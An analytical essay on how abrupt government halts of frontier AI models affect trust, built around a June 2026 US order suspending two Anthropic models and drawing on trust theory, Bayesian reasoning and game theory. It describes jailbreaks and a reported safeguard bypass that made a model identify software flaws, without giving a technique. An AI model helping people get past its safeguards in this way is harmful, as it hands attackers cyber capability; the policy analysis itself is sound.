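# Trust between governments, frontier AI developers and the public when regulators act abruptly

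## Who has to trust whom, and what makes a government decision abrupt

On 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it could only be sure of complying by switching both models off for all customers. The models stayed off for nearly three weeks.

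Such a decision involves three parties, and each relies on the other two for things it cannot fully check. Frontier developers train and release frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They need predictable rules, because a company preparing a launch has to know what findings would get its product withdrawn. They also need governments to keep secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has access to leading models before release and a privileged view of how companies build them. Leaked details about the models or how they are built could help a rival or an attacker.

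Governments can't find out everything about a new model themselves, so they need developers to be candid. The developer is usually the first to know what the model can do and where its protections fail. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a December 2026 release from 10 Downing Street, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls for developers to be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents".

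The public is the weakest of the three parties. It includes people who use the models, businesses that build on them, and people who have never used one but would suffer if somebody used one to attack a hospital. Hardly any of them can test a model or read a confidential government file, so they need both the developer and the regulator to be competent and honest. Customers also have to trust the developer with their data. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it could investigate misuse.

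### The models, their safeguards and the people who test them

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs smaller AI systems called classifiers that check each conversation for signs of harm, and searches past use for patterns of abuse. Anthropic concedes that no single safeguard is a perfect defence and relies on the combination. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that when a Fable 5 request set off a classifier, it went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a message told the user. This happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 came out on the same day as Fable 5, 9 June, with some safeguards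 lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past some of its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, such as most kinds of help with hacking. Anthropic holds that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that somebody will probably find universal ones in time. The company has an obvious interest in that view, but if it is right, the discovery of a jailbreak cannot be the threshold for a halt, since every model on the market would meet it.

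A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous, because how much it unlocks is separate from how harmful the unlocked behaviour is. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made roughly this point in June. Hadas Gold reported for CNN, in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*, that Sacks found it hard to see how a jailbreak that let someone operate a cyber weapon could be anything but serious. Whether the June jailbreak did that is a factual dispute that calling it "narrow" doesn't settle.

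In pre-release testing, a government or outside body evaluates a model and its safeguards before the public can use it. Testing can measure what the model can do with its safeguards off and how hard they are to get past when they are on. The British institute's December 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were of the first kind. According to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report from TRT Haber, the model beat the institute's most advanced cyberattack test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing. Staff had expected the test to last for months. The institute had tested a version without the public model's safeguards, and OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter ones. The result is therefore strong evidence of the model's capability but weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could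 get from it. If a government halts a model because of one kind of finding while the public hears about the other, everybody is likely to be confused.

One of the two government testers that recur in the record is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced it as a reform of the earlier US AI Safety Institute. It was called CAISI at the time of the June order and became CAISSI in the autumn, with "Super Intelligence" in its title. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explained that a late-September executive order had told federal agencies to use that phrase instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from the federal standards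 agency NIST, the body makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. The page also describes it as industry's main point of contact in government and lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad among its tasks. These roles may reassure developers, but sceptical members of the public may wonder whether the tester serves them or the industry.

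The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By its own figures from mid-2026, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120 million in October. Anthropic says that the US government and AISI spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, alongside private testers. Their testing did not prevent the order in June, which came three days after the launch.

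### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to depend on another party whose conduct one cannot fully check. This shortens the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), on which much later research builds. In the full definition, one party accepts being vulnerable to another because it expects the other to do something that matters to the first party, whether or not it can monitor or control the other's conduct. Without vulnerability, there is no need for trust. For example, a government that could see everything inside a developer's offices would not need to trust the developer.

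Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and good intent that would justify trusting a party. Mayer and colleagues divide it into three factors. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. The three can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. An agency might be honest and well-meaning and still misread what a jailbreak demonstrates. It might also read the demonstration correctly and use it against a company it was already quarrelling with. Gold recounts that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. An observer who knew this in June had reason to ask about motive even if the technical finding was sound.

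Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. People may cooperate without trust if they face punishment for refusing. Anthropic obeyed the June order and, in the same statement, called it a misunderstanding, so we can't tell from its compliance whether it trusted the government. Someone can also be predictable without being trusted. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone knows what will happen, so nobody brings bad news. A regulator who reliably punished developers for reporting jailbreaks would be predictable in the same way. Rules can therefore be predictable, as developers need, and still discourage the candour that governments need.

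The model was designed for one specific party trusting another inside an organisation, and it deliberately excludes trust as a broader social phenomenon, so applying it to millions of people and a federal department is a stretch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports that most philosophers would accept talk of trust in institutions only to the extent that it shares important features with trust between people. Benevolence is the factor that applies least well to institutions, because companies seek profit and a regulator's first duty is to the public rather than to the developer it regulates.

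Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires good intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell Hardin thought it enough that the trusted party wants to keep the relationship going and so treats our interests as part of its own. Annette Baier thought goodwill was necessary, because without it a failure could disappoint us but never betray us. Hardin's less demanding view looks more realistic for governments and companies. If a developer reports its failures because it will need the regulator's good opinion next year, the regulator still learns about them. But the encyclopedia raises the strong objection that a party can keep a relationship going while ignoring some of our interests, as long as we don't know it is doing so. A developer could do this by not disclosing an AI model's risks.

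The British philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls more trust a stupid aim. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust. O'Neill says that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." Placing trust well means judging whether a party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. People can also be wrong to refuse trust. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill compares Madoff's clients with parents who refused the measles vaccine out of misplaced mistrust and exposed their own and other people's children to the disease.

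A fall in trust after a halt can therefore be the correct response. If the government has found a serious flaw that the developer missed or hid, confidence in the developer should drop. If the flaw turns out to be trivial, confidence in the government should drop, and a poll that showed no change would be worrying. It would be more useful to know whether trust moved closer to what each party deserved, which a simple count of who trusts whom cannot show.

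Trust can suffer even when nobody has lied or made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, because good evidence supports it, from trust that is well-grounded, because the other party really is trustworthy. The same distinction applies to distrust. If a regulator is right to halt a model but publishes nothing, people who then withhold their trust are reasoning well from the evidence they have, even though they are wrong about the regulator.

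O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that deception, not secrecy, undermines trust. Patients trust doctors who keep confidences, and publishing far more information has not made people more trusting. In her view, people need to be able to trace a claim to its source and check it in some way. By this reasoning, a government could withhold the instructions for a jailbreak and still be trusted, provided that someone competent can examine its claim. Her argument is philosophical and draws on everyday cases, so whether the public would accept a check it cannot see for itself remains an empirical question.

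### Six tests for a halt

A halt is any order or request that stops or restricts access to a product, even if the government later lifts it. An abrupt intervention is a binding, or effectively binding, government decision about an AI model that comes with little notice and outside any procedure set in advance. Some of the critics in June objected less to the government's power than to the way it used it. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University whom Gold quotes, grants that national security demands discretion and faults "the absence of any meaningful process". Six questions make those complaints checkable:

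1. How much notice did the developer get? In June, a source close to Anthropic told CNN, it was 90 minutes.
2. Had the government set a threshold beforehand, so that a developer could tell what finding would lead to a halt?
3. Did the order state its reasons, specifically enough for someone to dispute them? "National security" names a field of concern. The June letter, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific details beyond that.
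4. Did the affected party see the evidence? Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence, and that it had to work out for itself which report lay behind the order.
5. Did the developer have a chance to reply to someone with the power to change the decision, before it took effect or soon after?
6. Is there a date for review, when the order lapses unless somebody renews it?

Most of what is known about June on these points comes from the company, and the Commerce Department did not respond to CNN's questions.

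A regulator can act quickly and still have good evidence, so speed may not be a fault at all. On 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, as The Straits Times reported. They acted very fast, but for a specific and public reason. A regulator could also spend a year on a decision and still base it on a rumour. Not all of the six tests delay a decision. A long notice period, or a hearing before the order takes effect, can be dangerous if it gives attackers days to exploit a flaw. But a government sets its threshold before any emergency, and it can send its reasons and a review date with the order and share the evidence with the developer in confidence. Urgency is therefore a good excuse for not giving notice or hearing the developer first, but a much weaker one for failing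 the other tests.

A review date also has the merit of making an agency vulnerable, because its order expires unless the agency can defend it again. O'Neill trusts the shop that sells her socks because it makes itself vulnerable to her in a similar way, by taking them back without asking questions. But an agency could satisfy the third test on paper with a paragraph of boilerplate, and O'Neill warns that accountability systems may undermine trust when they produce paperwork that outsiders cannot use.

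Several kinds of evidence bear on how abrupt halts affect trust. Theory can predict which way trust should move, but not how far. The June case is rich in detail, but nobody can observe how that month would have gone without the order, and the companies and allied governments that reacted to it had interests of their own. Earlier blocks in other countries allow comparison across products and laws. Experiments come closest to isolating cause and effect, though mostly outside AI, and vaccine suspensions show how real publics react to a sudden official stop. Surveys record attitudes, which, as O'Neill notes, may have no basis in evidence about who is trustworthy. What customers do when they have an alternative is often a better guide. Legal rules and testing records show which protections exist and how they work, but not whether they increase anyone's trust.

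## Theory of how a sudden decision raises or lowers trust

When an impartial observer sees a government halt an AI model and later learns whether the halt was justified, probability theory specifies exactly how much the observer's opinion of the regulator should change. Real people depart from this in several ways, and most theories of lost trust are about one of them.

### What one halt should do to an observer's opinion

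The numbers in this example are illustrative. The public gives a probability of 0.70 to the regulator being careful and 0.30 to its being careless. A careful regulator's halts prove justified 80% of the time, and a careless one's 30%. The next halt therefore has a 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.65 chance of proving justified. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the regulator is careful:

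- after a justified halt, 0.56 / 0.65 ≈ 0.86
- after an unjustified halt, 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40

One bad halt lowers the public's trust in the regulator by 0.30, while one good halt raises it by only 0.16. The drop is larger because the public thought a bad halt less likely to begin with, so it learns more from one. Weighted by their chances, the trust levels after a good halt and a bad halt average 0.65 × 0.86 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.70, which is where the public started. The average matches the starting level whatever numbers are used, because someone who expected the next halt to lower their trust on average would have reason to lower it now.

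Trust can still fall if the regulator is careless. On average, one halt would leave public trust at about 0.54 if the regulator is careless and about 0.77 if it is careful. But the fall for a careless regulator is a correction, which O'Neill would call trust intelligently refused. If abrupt halts do lasting damage to trust in careful regulators, there must be another mechanism.

These figures assume that the observer learns which kind of halt it was. If the evidence stays secret and careful and careless regulators issue halts equally often, the halt carries no information and the public's trust stays at 0.70. It cannot rise to 0.86 for a careful regulator or fall to 0.40 for a careless one. If the public believes that careless regulators halt models twice as often as careful ones, an unexplained halt lowers trust from 0.70 to 0.54.

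People can also treat an agency's silence as evidence that a halt was unjustified. If they think that agencies publish their reasons for half of their justified halts and for none of the unjustified ones, trust in an agency that publishes nothing drops to 0.62. If they think agencies always publish their reasons for justified halts, trust drops to 0.40, the same level as if the halt had been exposed as a mistake. An agency with a good reason for secrecy loses as much trust as one with something to hide.

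A trusted reviewer can make up for most of the information that secrecy withholds from the public, without anyone publishing the jailbreak. Suppose a reviewer with access to the file announces only whether the halt was justified, and is wrong one time in ten. A favourable verdict raises the public's trust to 0.84 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.48, close to the 0.86 and 0.40 that full disclosure would produce. This assumes the public knows how reliable the reviewer is. If people suspected the reviewer of always siding with the agency, the verdict would affect their trust much less.

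### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

The best-known candidate for a further mechanism is the psychologist Paul Slovic's "asymmetry principle", which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his evidence on nuclear power, bad events moved people's self-reported trust much more than good ones did. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic attributed conflicts over risk mainly to distrust, not to the public's ignorance or irrationality. He saw these conflicts as a side effect of participatory democracy, amplified by social and technological changes that systematically destroy trust.

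That finding alone doesn't show a bias, since the rational public in the example also lost more trust from an unjustified halt than it gained from a justified one. People who already distrust the regulator make a better test. If a rational public starts at 0.20 instead of 0.70, a justified halt should raise its belief by 0.20, to 0.40, and an unjustified one should lower it by only 0.13, because this public expects a justified halt less.

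In a survey on nuclear power reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002), people with little trust in the industry judged bad news to be more informative than good news. They also rated both kinds of news as less positive than trusting people did. People can judge news informative without changing their minds, and a distrustful person may suspect that the industry planted the good news. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with the simple Bayesian picture.

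The main objection to Slovic is that such results reflect people's existing beliefs. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad events again had more impact than good ones, but British opinion leaned against such food, so people could have been interpreting events to fit their existing views. This largely explained the pattern among people with clear views for or against the food. People in the middle were still more affected by bad news.

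The asymmetry still holds among people without firm views, a smaller group than Slovic supposed. That group could be important for AI, since few people can hold firm views about a testing body like CAISI. But they may borrow a view from elsewhere, such as their opinion of the president or of technology companies. A halt would then mostly drive existing camps further apart, and this might not show up in average levels of trust.

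The effect on trust also seems to depend on the kind of news. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, predicted a weaker asymmetry for news about an agency's general policies than for news about concrete events. Eiser and White, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, report that news about policies affects trust more than news about events. If that holds for AI regulation, publishing a rule for when to halt a model could raise trust in a regulator more than one halt that turns out well.

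Eiser and White also identify an error that raises trust, the false alarm. In signal detection theory, which they use, a false alarm means the manager acted when the danger wasn't real, and a miss means the manager failed to act when it was. A false alarm is much more likely than a miss to impress people, because it can show that the manager takes safety seriously. A mistaken halt might therefore do less damage than the 0.40 in the example implies, at least among people who lose nothing from it.

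### Fair procedure

People also see how a government reached its decision. Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale, studies procedural justice, meaning people's own judgements of whether a procedure is fair. His *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* divides these judgements into two parts. The first is about how the authority decides, including whether it is neutral and gives those affected a voice. The second is about how it treats people, including whether it shows them respect. On this theory, an authority can keep its legitimacy after an unwelcome decision if people think it decided fairly.

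A halt at 90 minutes' notice, with no chance to reply, does poorly on voice, the chance to be heard, even if the technical finding is sound. Secrecy can be compatible with the theory's standards, because an agency can hear the developer's side in confidence and apply the same test to every company without publishing anything dangerous.

It is less clear how much this matters to people who only watch from a distance. When Tyler wrote *Governing amid Diversity*, a sizeable literature on people's own experiences with legal, political and managerial authorities already supported the theory, but recent studies had been less consistent. Tyler ran two experiments and a survey about the US Congress to separate the effect of fair lawmaking from the effect of agreeing with what Congress decided. A developer's dealings with a regulator resemble the personal experiences in the older literature. For most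 of the public, a halt is roughly like an act of Congress, which they hear about on the news.

*How do the courts create popular legitimacy?* offers a possible rival explanation of why fairness matters. People may use the fairness of a court's procedure to estimate whether the court found the truth and punished justly. In the earlier example, people would treat a fair procedure as evidence that the halt was justified.

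The two explanations predict different outcomes when a regulator follows a fair procedure but makes the wrong decision. If people value fairness for its own sake, the regulator keeps much of their trust. If they value it only as a sign of accuracy, the fair procedure stops protecting that trust once the error becomes known. Regulators who hope that a hearing will shield them from the consequences of a mistake are assuming that the first explanation is correct. Experiments on explaining official decisions provide some evidence on whether they are right.

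### Promises a government can keep

Developers also have reason for distrust because they have to guess what the government will do next time. A policy can be the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But people know that once the houses are up, protecting them will be better than letting them flood, so they build, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted. This can happen even if the government is neither greedy nor divided. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result was surprising because the problem arises even in a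 society of identical households.

A government that wants companies to report jailbreaks they find in their own models may promise not to halt models over minor findings. Once a company has reported one, the government has the information it wanted and less reason to keep the promise. The official handling the report will be blamed if somebody uses the jailbreak, so a halt is the safe choice. The company can foresee this and may report late, vaguely or not at all. The government then loses the information it most needs, even though nobody has acted in bad faith. A single abrupt halt would be enough to show every other developer that it can't rely on such a promise.

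Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that the government can't easily abandon. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that England's new constitutional arrangements after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 let the government commit credibly to property rights. PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* summarizes their point that a rule works quite differently when the sovereign can readily revise it than when it is fixed. A published threshold for halting AI models would therefore reassure developers much less if the agency could rewrite it overnight.

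Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, models government debt in an economy divided between owners of land and owners of capital. He argues that giving more bodies a veto can make the government's promises more credible, depending on how partisan interests line up. Applied to AI, his argument suggests that review by a court or legislature would reassure developers only if some of its members would object to a bad halt, so review by a legislature eager to punish the halted company would not reassure them.

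A fixed rule can also be wrong about a danger that nobody foresaw, though making the rule depend on circumstances reduces this problem. A government might promise to act at once on evidence of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, and to hear the developer first about anything narrower. It would give up the freedom to decide afterwards which case it is in. Some dangers will fit no category written in advance, and for those a government has to keep some discretion and accept that developers will worry about it.

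### False alarms and later warnings

A halt that proves unnecessary may also weaken the next one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, which are useful to study because false alarms are common. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a study of four surveys with 4,162 responses in the southeastern United States, reports that an average of 75% of US tornado warnings are false alarms.

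*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* notes that earlier research had found little evidence that people respond less to warnings after false alarms, although intuition and theory both predict it. The paper tests for the effect in American casualty records from 1986 onwards. Laboratory work is more supportive. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which false alarms contributed to people ignoring weather warnings, and calls it the first evidence of this effect.

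The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports LeClerc and Joslyn's finding that a warning works better when it states how likely the event is. This is because a forecast that gives a 30% chance of a storm isn't wrong if no storm comes. An official who said that a jailbreak had a one-in-ten chance of enabling a serious attack would have a similar defence, and wouldn't have to reveal how the jailbreak works. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) adds that openness by agencies can limit scepticism and strengthen trust in the message and its source.

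Halts differ from weather warnings in two ways that weaken the comparison. People can ignore a warning, but a developer has to obey a binding order whether or not it believes the government. The cry-wolf effect would therefore have to work on those whose cooperation is voluntary, such as allied governments deciding whether to follow, or customers deciding whether to look for a way around the restriction. People also know by the next morning whether a tornado came, whereas after a halt they will see no attack whether the order prevented one or there was never any danger. Without published test results, they will judge the halt by what they already thought of the agency.

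### When it makes sense to halt first

None of this makes it wrong to act quickly. A regulator with a credible report of a dangerous jailbreak has to choose before anybody knows whether the report is right, and waiting is a choice too. Suppose that tests could settle the matter. Let p be the chance that leaving the model online causes serious harm during the tests, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of taking the model offline for the same period. Halting while testing is worthwhile if

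p × H > C

With illustrative figures of $5 billion for H and $100 million for C, the threshold is 100 / 5,000, or 2%. The regulator can be 97% sure that nothing will happen and still be right to halt. This is the core of the case for acting first, and it is a strong one. The same reasoning means that most halts by a sensible regulator could look needless afterwards.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm the halt prevents. If other models already give attackers 90% of the same help, switching this one off removes only a tenth of the harm, so H falls to $500 million and the threshold rises to 20%. This case is not purely hypothetical, since other models were found to match Fable 5. A regulator therefore needs to compare the model with what attackers can already get, which a test of the model alone can't do.

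Lost trust belongs in the sum as well. Say that a false alarm costs $100 million in future cooperation, for example because developers report fewer flaws. Call this cost T. It falls due only when there was no harm to prevent, with probability 1 − p, so the condition becomes

p × H > C + (1 − p) × T

and the threshold is (C + T) / (H + T). For the original case it rises from 2% to about 3.9%. When other models offer 90% of the same help, it rises from 20% to 33%. Trust is thus a weak argument against halting a uniquely dangerous model and a much stronger one against halting a model that is little worse than its rivals.

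| Illustrative case | Threshold without a trust cost | Threshold with a $100 million trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| Halt prevents all of a $5 billion harm | 2% | 3.9% |
| Other models give attackers 90% of the same help | 20% | 33% |

A regulator that waits and is wrong loses trust too. If a preventable attack would cost another $1 billion in lost confidence, the 3.9% falls to about 3.3%. Nobody knows how large either loss of trust would be. The formula also counts a halt as a false alarm when the danger was real but no attacker happened to exploit it, which is harsh on the regulator. Regulators have some control over T. If the mechanisms above are right, giving notice of the reasons, holding a fair hearing soon afterwards and stating a probability should all reduce it, so a regulator with good procedures can justify halting on weaker evidence.

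Each clean test lowers p, and once p falls below the threshold, the calculation no longer supports the halt. A regulator that used the 2% figure to justify an order on the first day can't use the same reasoning to keep it in force after two weeks of clean tests.

### Games between users, developers and regulators

In practice, a regulator's conduct depends on what it gains from being careful, which depends on how users and developers behave. The discussion so far has instead treated the regulator as careful or careless by nature. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) studies these incentives with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever behaviour works better for others like them and don't have to be fully rational or well informed.

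The paper models users, developers and regulators as three populations. Users either trust and adopt an AI system or don't use it. Developers either pay extra to make it safe or cut corners. Regulators either pay to enforce the rules or leave them unenforced. With the paper's values for cheap regulation, the payoffs when users adopt are as follows.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
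|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 4ε | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lax | 4ε | 4 | 4 |

The symbol ε is the share of the normal benefit that an unsafe product still provides, and it is negative if the product does net harm. If users stay away, no one benefits, but developers and regulators still bear any costs of safety and enforcement.

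The main result follows from the last column, where a lax regulator gets a higher payoff than one that enforces the rules, whatever the developer does. Regulators therefore stop enforcing the rules, and developers then have no incentive to make their products safe. Users adopt these unsafe products if ε is positive and abandon AI if it is negative. Heavier fines don't help, because no regulator imposes them. Alalawi and colleagues attribute the failure to users and developers being unable to tell regulators who enforce the rules from those who don't.

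One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, but in some of the paper's simulations this works only for a while. Once developers behave safely, regulators have nobody to catch and stop earning the reward. They then relax, unsafe products return, and the cycle repeats.

The other remedy is to let users see the regulator's record and adopt AI only if that record is good. When every developer is safe, a lax regulator then loses its users and gets a payoff of 0 instead of 4, while a careful one still gets 3.5, so the regulator does better by being careful. If enforcement costs 5 instead of 0.5, however, the careful regulator gets −1, and being lax is better again. Frontier models are expensive to test, so this is a realistic worry, and the paper recommends public investment in testing capacity.

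A halt based on secret evidence leaves users unable to tell whether the regulator did its job. Alalawi and colleagues find that careful regulation dies out under this condition. In their model, secrecy also removes the regulator's reason to be careful, whereas in the Bayesian example it only kept the public's opinion from changing.

Users in that model see the regulator's record for free, and later papers cover cases where checking is costly. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often and has users deal with the same developer over many rounds. Some users always adopt, some never do, and others check every time. A more trusting type checks every round until it sees three safe rounds in a row, then checks one round out of four.

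Three stable outcomes are possible: safe products that are widely used, unsafe products that are widely used, and unsafe products that nobody uses. The first is stable only if the penalty for unsafe products exceeds the extra cost of safety. But low-cost checks by users can make developers safer even when the penalty is too small. In one set of simulations with a penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, developers still moved to full safety when checks had a low cost. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

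The checking cost at which the collapse occurs depends on how people learn. When Bashir and colleagues replaced imitation with trial and error, safe development held up at higher checking costs, and with a lot of experimentation 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. In both versions, raising the cost of checking made safe development less common. Published test results and independent audits lower that cost, while secrecy raises it.

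Most people rely on journalists to check on developers and regulators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators as a fourth group, who can investigate either developers or regulators, and concludes that good governance depends partly on the costs and incentives of good commentary. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the regulator and finds that media can sometimes keep developers honest without one.

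Under the model's payoffs, if every user relies on a good news source, a developer gains from safety only when the source is right with a probability above 1/2 + c/(2b), where c is the extra cost of safety and b is the value of adoption to the developer. If safety costs a quarter of that value, the source has to be right more than 62.5% of the time. Reporters who can't see the evidence and have to guess are right half of the time, so the developer never gains from safety.

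Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, 2025) had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the original three-way game. When users could condition their trust on the regulator's record, GPT-4o became more trusting and cooperative in single-round games, while Mistral Large became less so. Neither model is a good stand-in for the public, and their opposite results are a reason not to treat such simulations as forecasts of human behaviour.

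The games with human-style players also leave out differences among users and among developers. They omit people who never use AI but could suffer from an attack, although these are the people a halt is supposed to protect. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, identifies how public scandals change developers' incentives as an open question.

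A more serious limitation here is that regulators in these games never punish a developer who has complied. Wrongful penalties are easy to add to the game of Alalawi and colleagues. If an enforcing regulator always catches unsafe developers but also penalises safe ones with probability e, the advantage of being safe shrinks from 1.5 − 0.5 to 1.5 × (1 − e) − 0.5, and disappears when e reaches two thirds. Developers with these payoffs would therefore tolerate many mistakes. In practice they might leave the country or stop reporting flaws long before that point, but the game gives them neither option. The game also has many regulators, and the unsuccessful ones copy their more successful peers. A country with a single AI regulator has no such competition, so a careless agency could stay careless for years.

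## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The case for halting a model first and testing it afterwards depends on how much harm the halt prevents. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about this for a model already in public use. Much of what is known comes from unnamed officials and people close to the company, who were negotiating with each other while talking to reporters.

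### From the launch to the restoration

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class, to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. It did not release the model to the public because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners.

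Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but stressed that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

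Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a call at 1 pm, Washington time, to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Anthropic did not take them down. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on President Trump's instructions and told him to expect a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm.

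Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The letter required Anthropic to get one before sending either model to any country or giving access to any foreign national, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. Lawyers have questioned whether the export rules cover a model that people use remotely, but Anthropic complied anyway. The order took effect immediately, and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 pm.

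By then Amodei had called Lutnick back to say that the letter meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official recalled in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The order's text was about foreigners, but Lutnick meant it to take the models away from Americans too, so anyone who read only the text would have misunderstood what the government wanted.

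Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder, reviewed the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office took part. One source told Axios that this was far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally involve.

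On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means the models reaching people who should not have them. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it was withdrawn.

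The government kept informal control over Mythos 5 after its formal control ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to anyone, but it was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could regain access.

### The government's case

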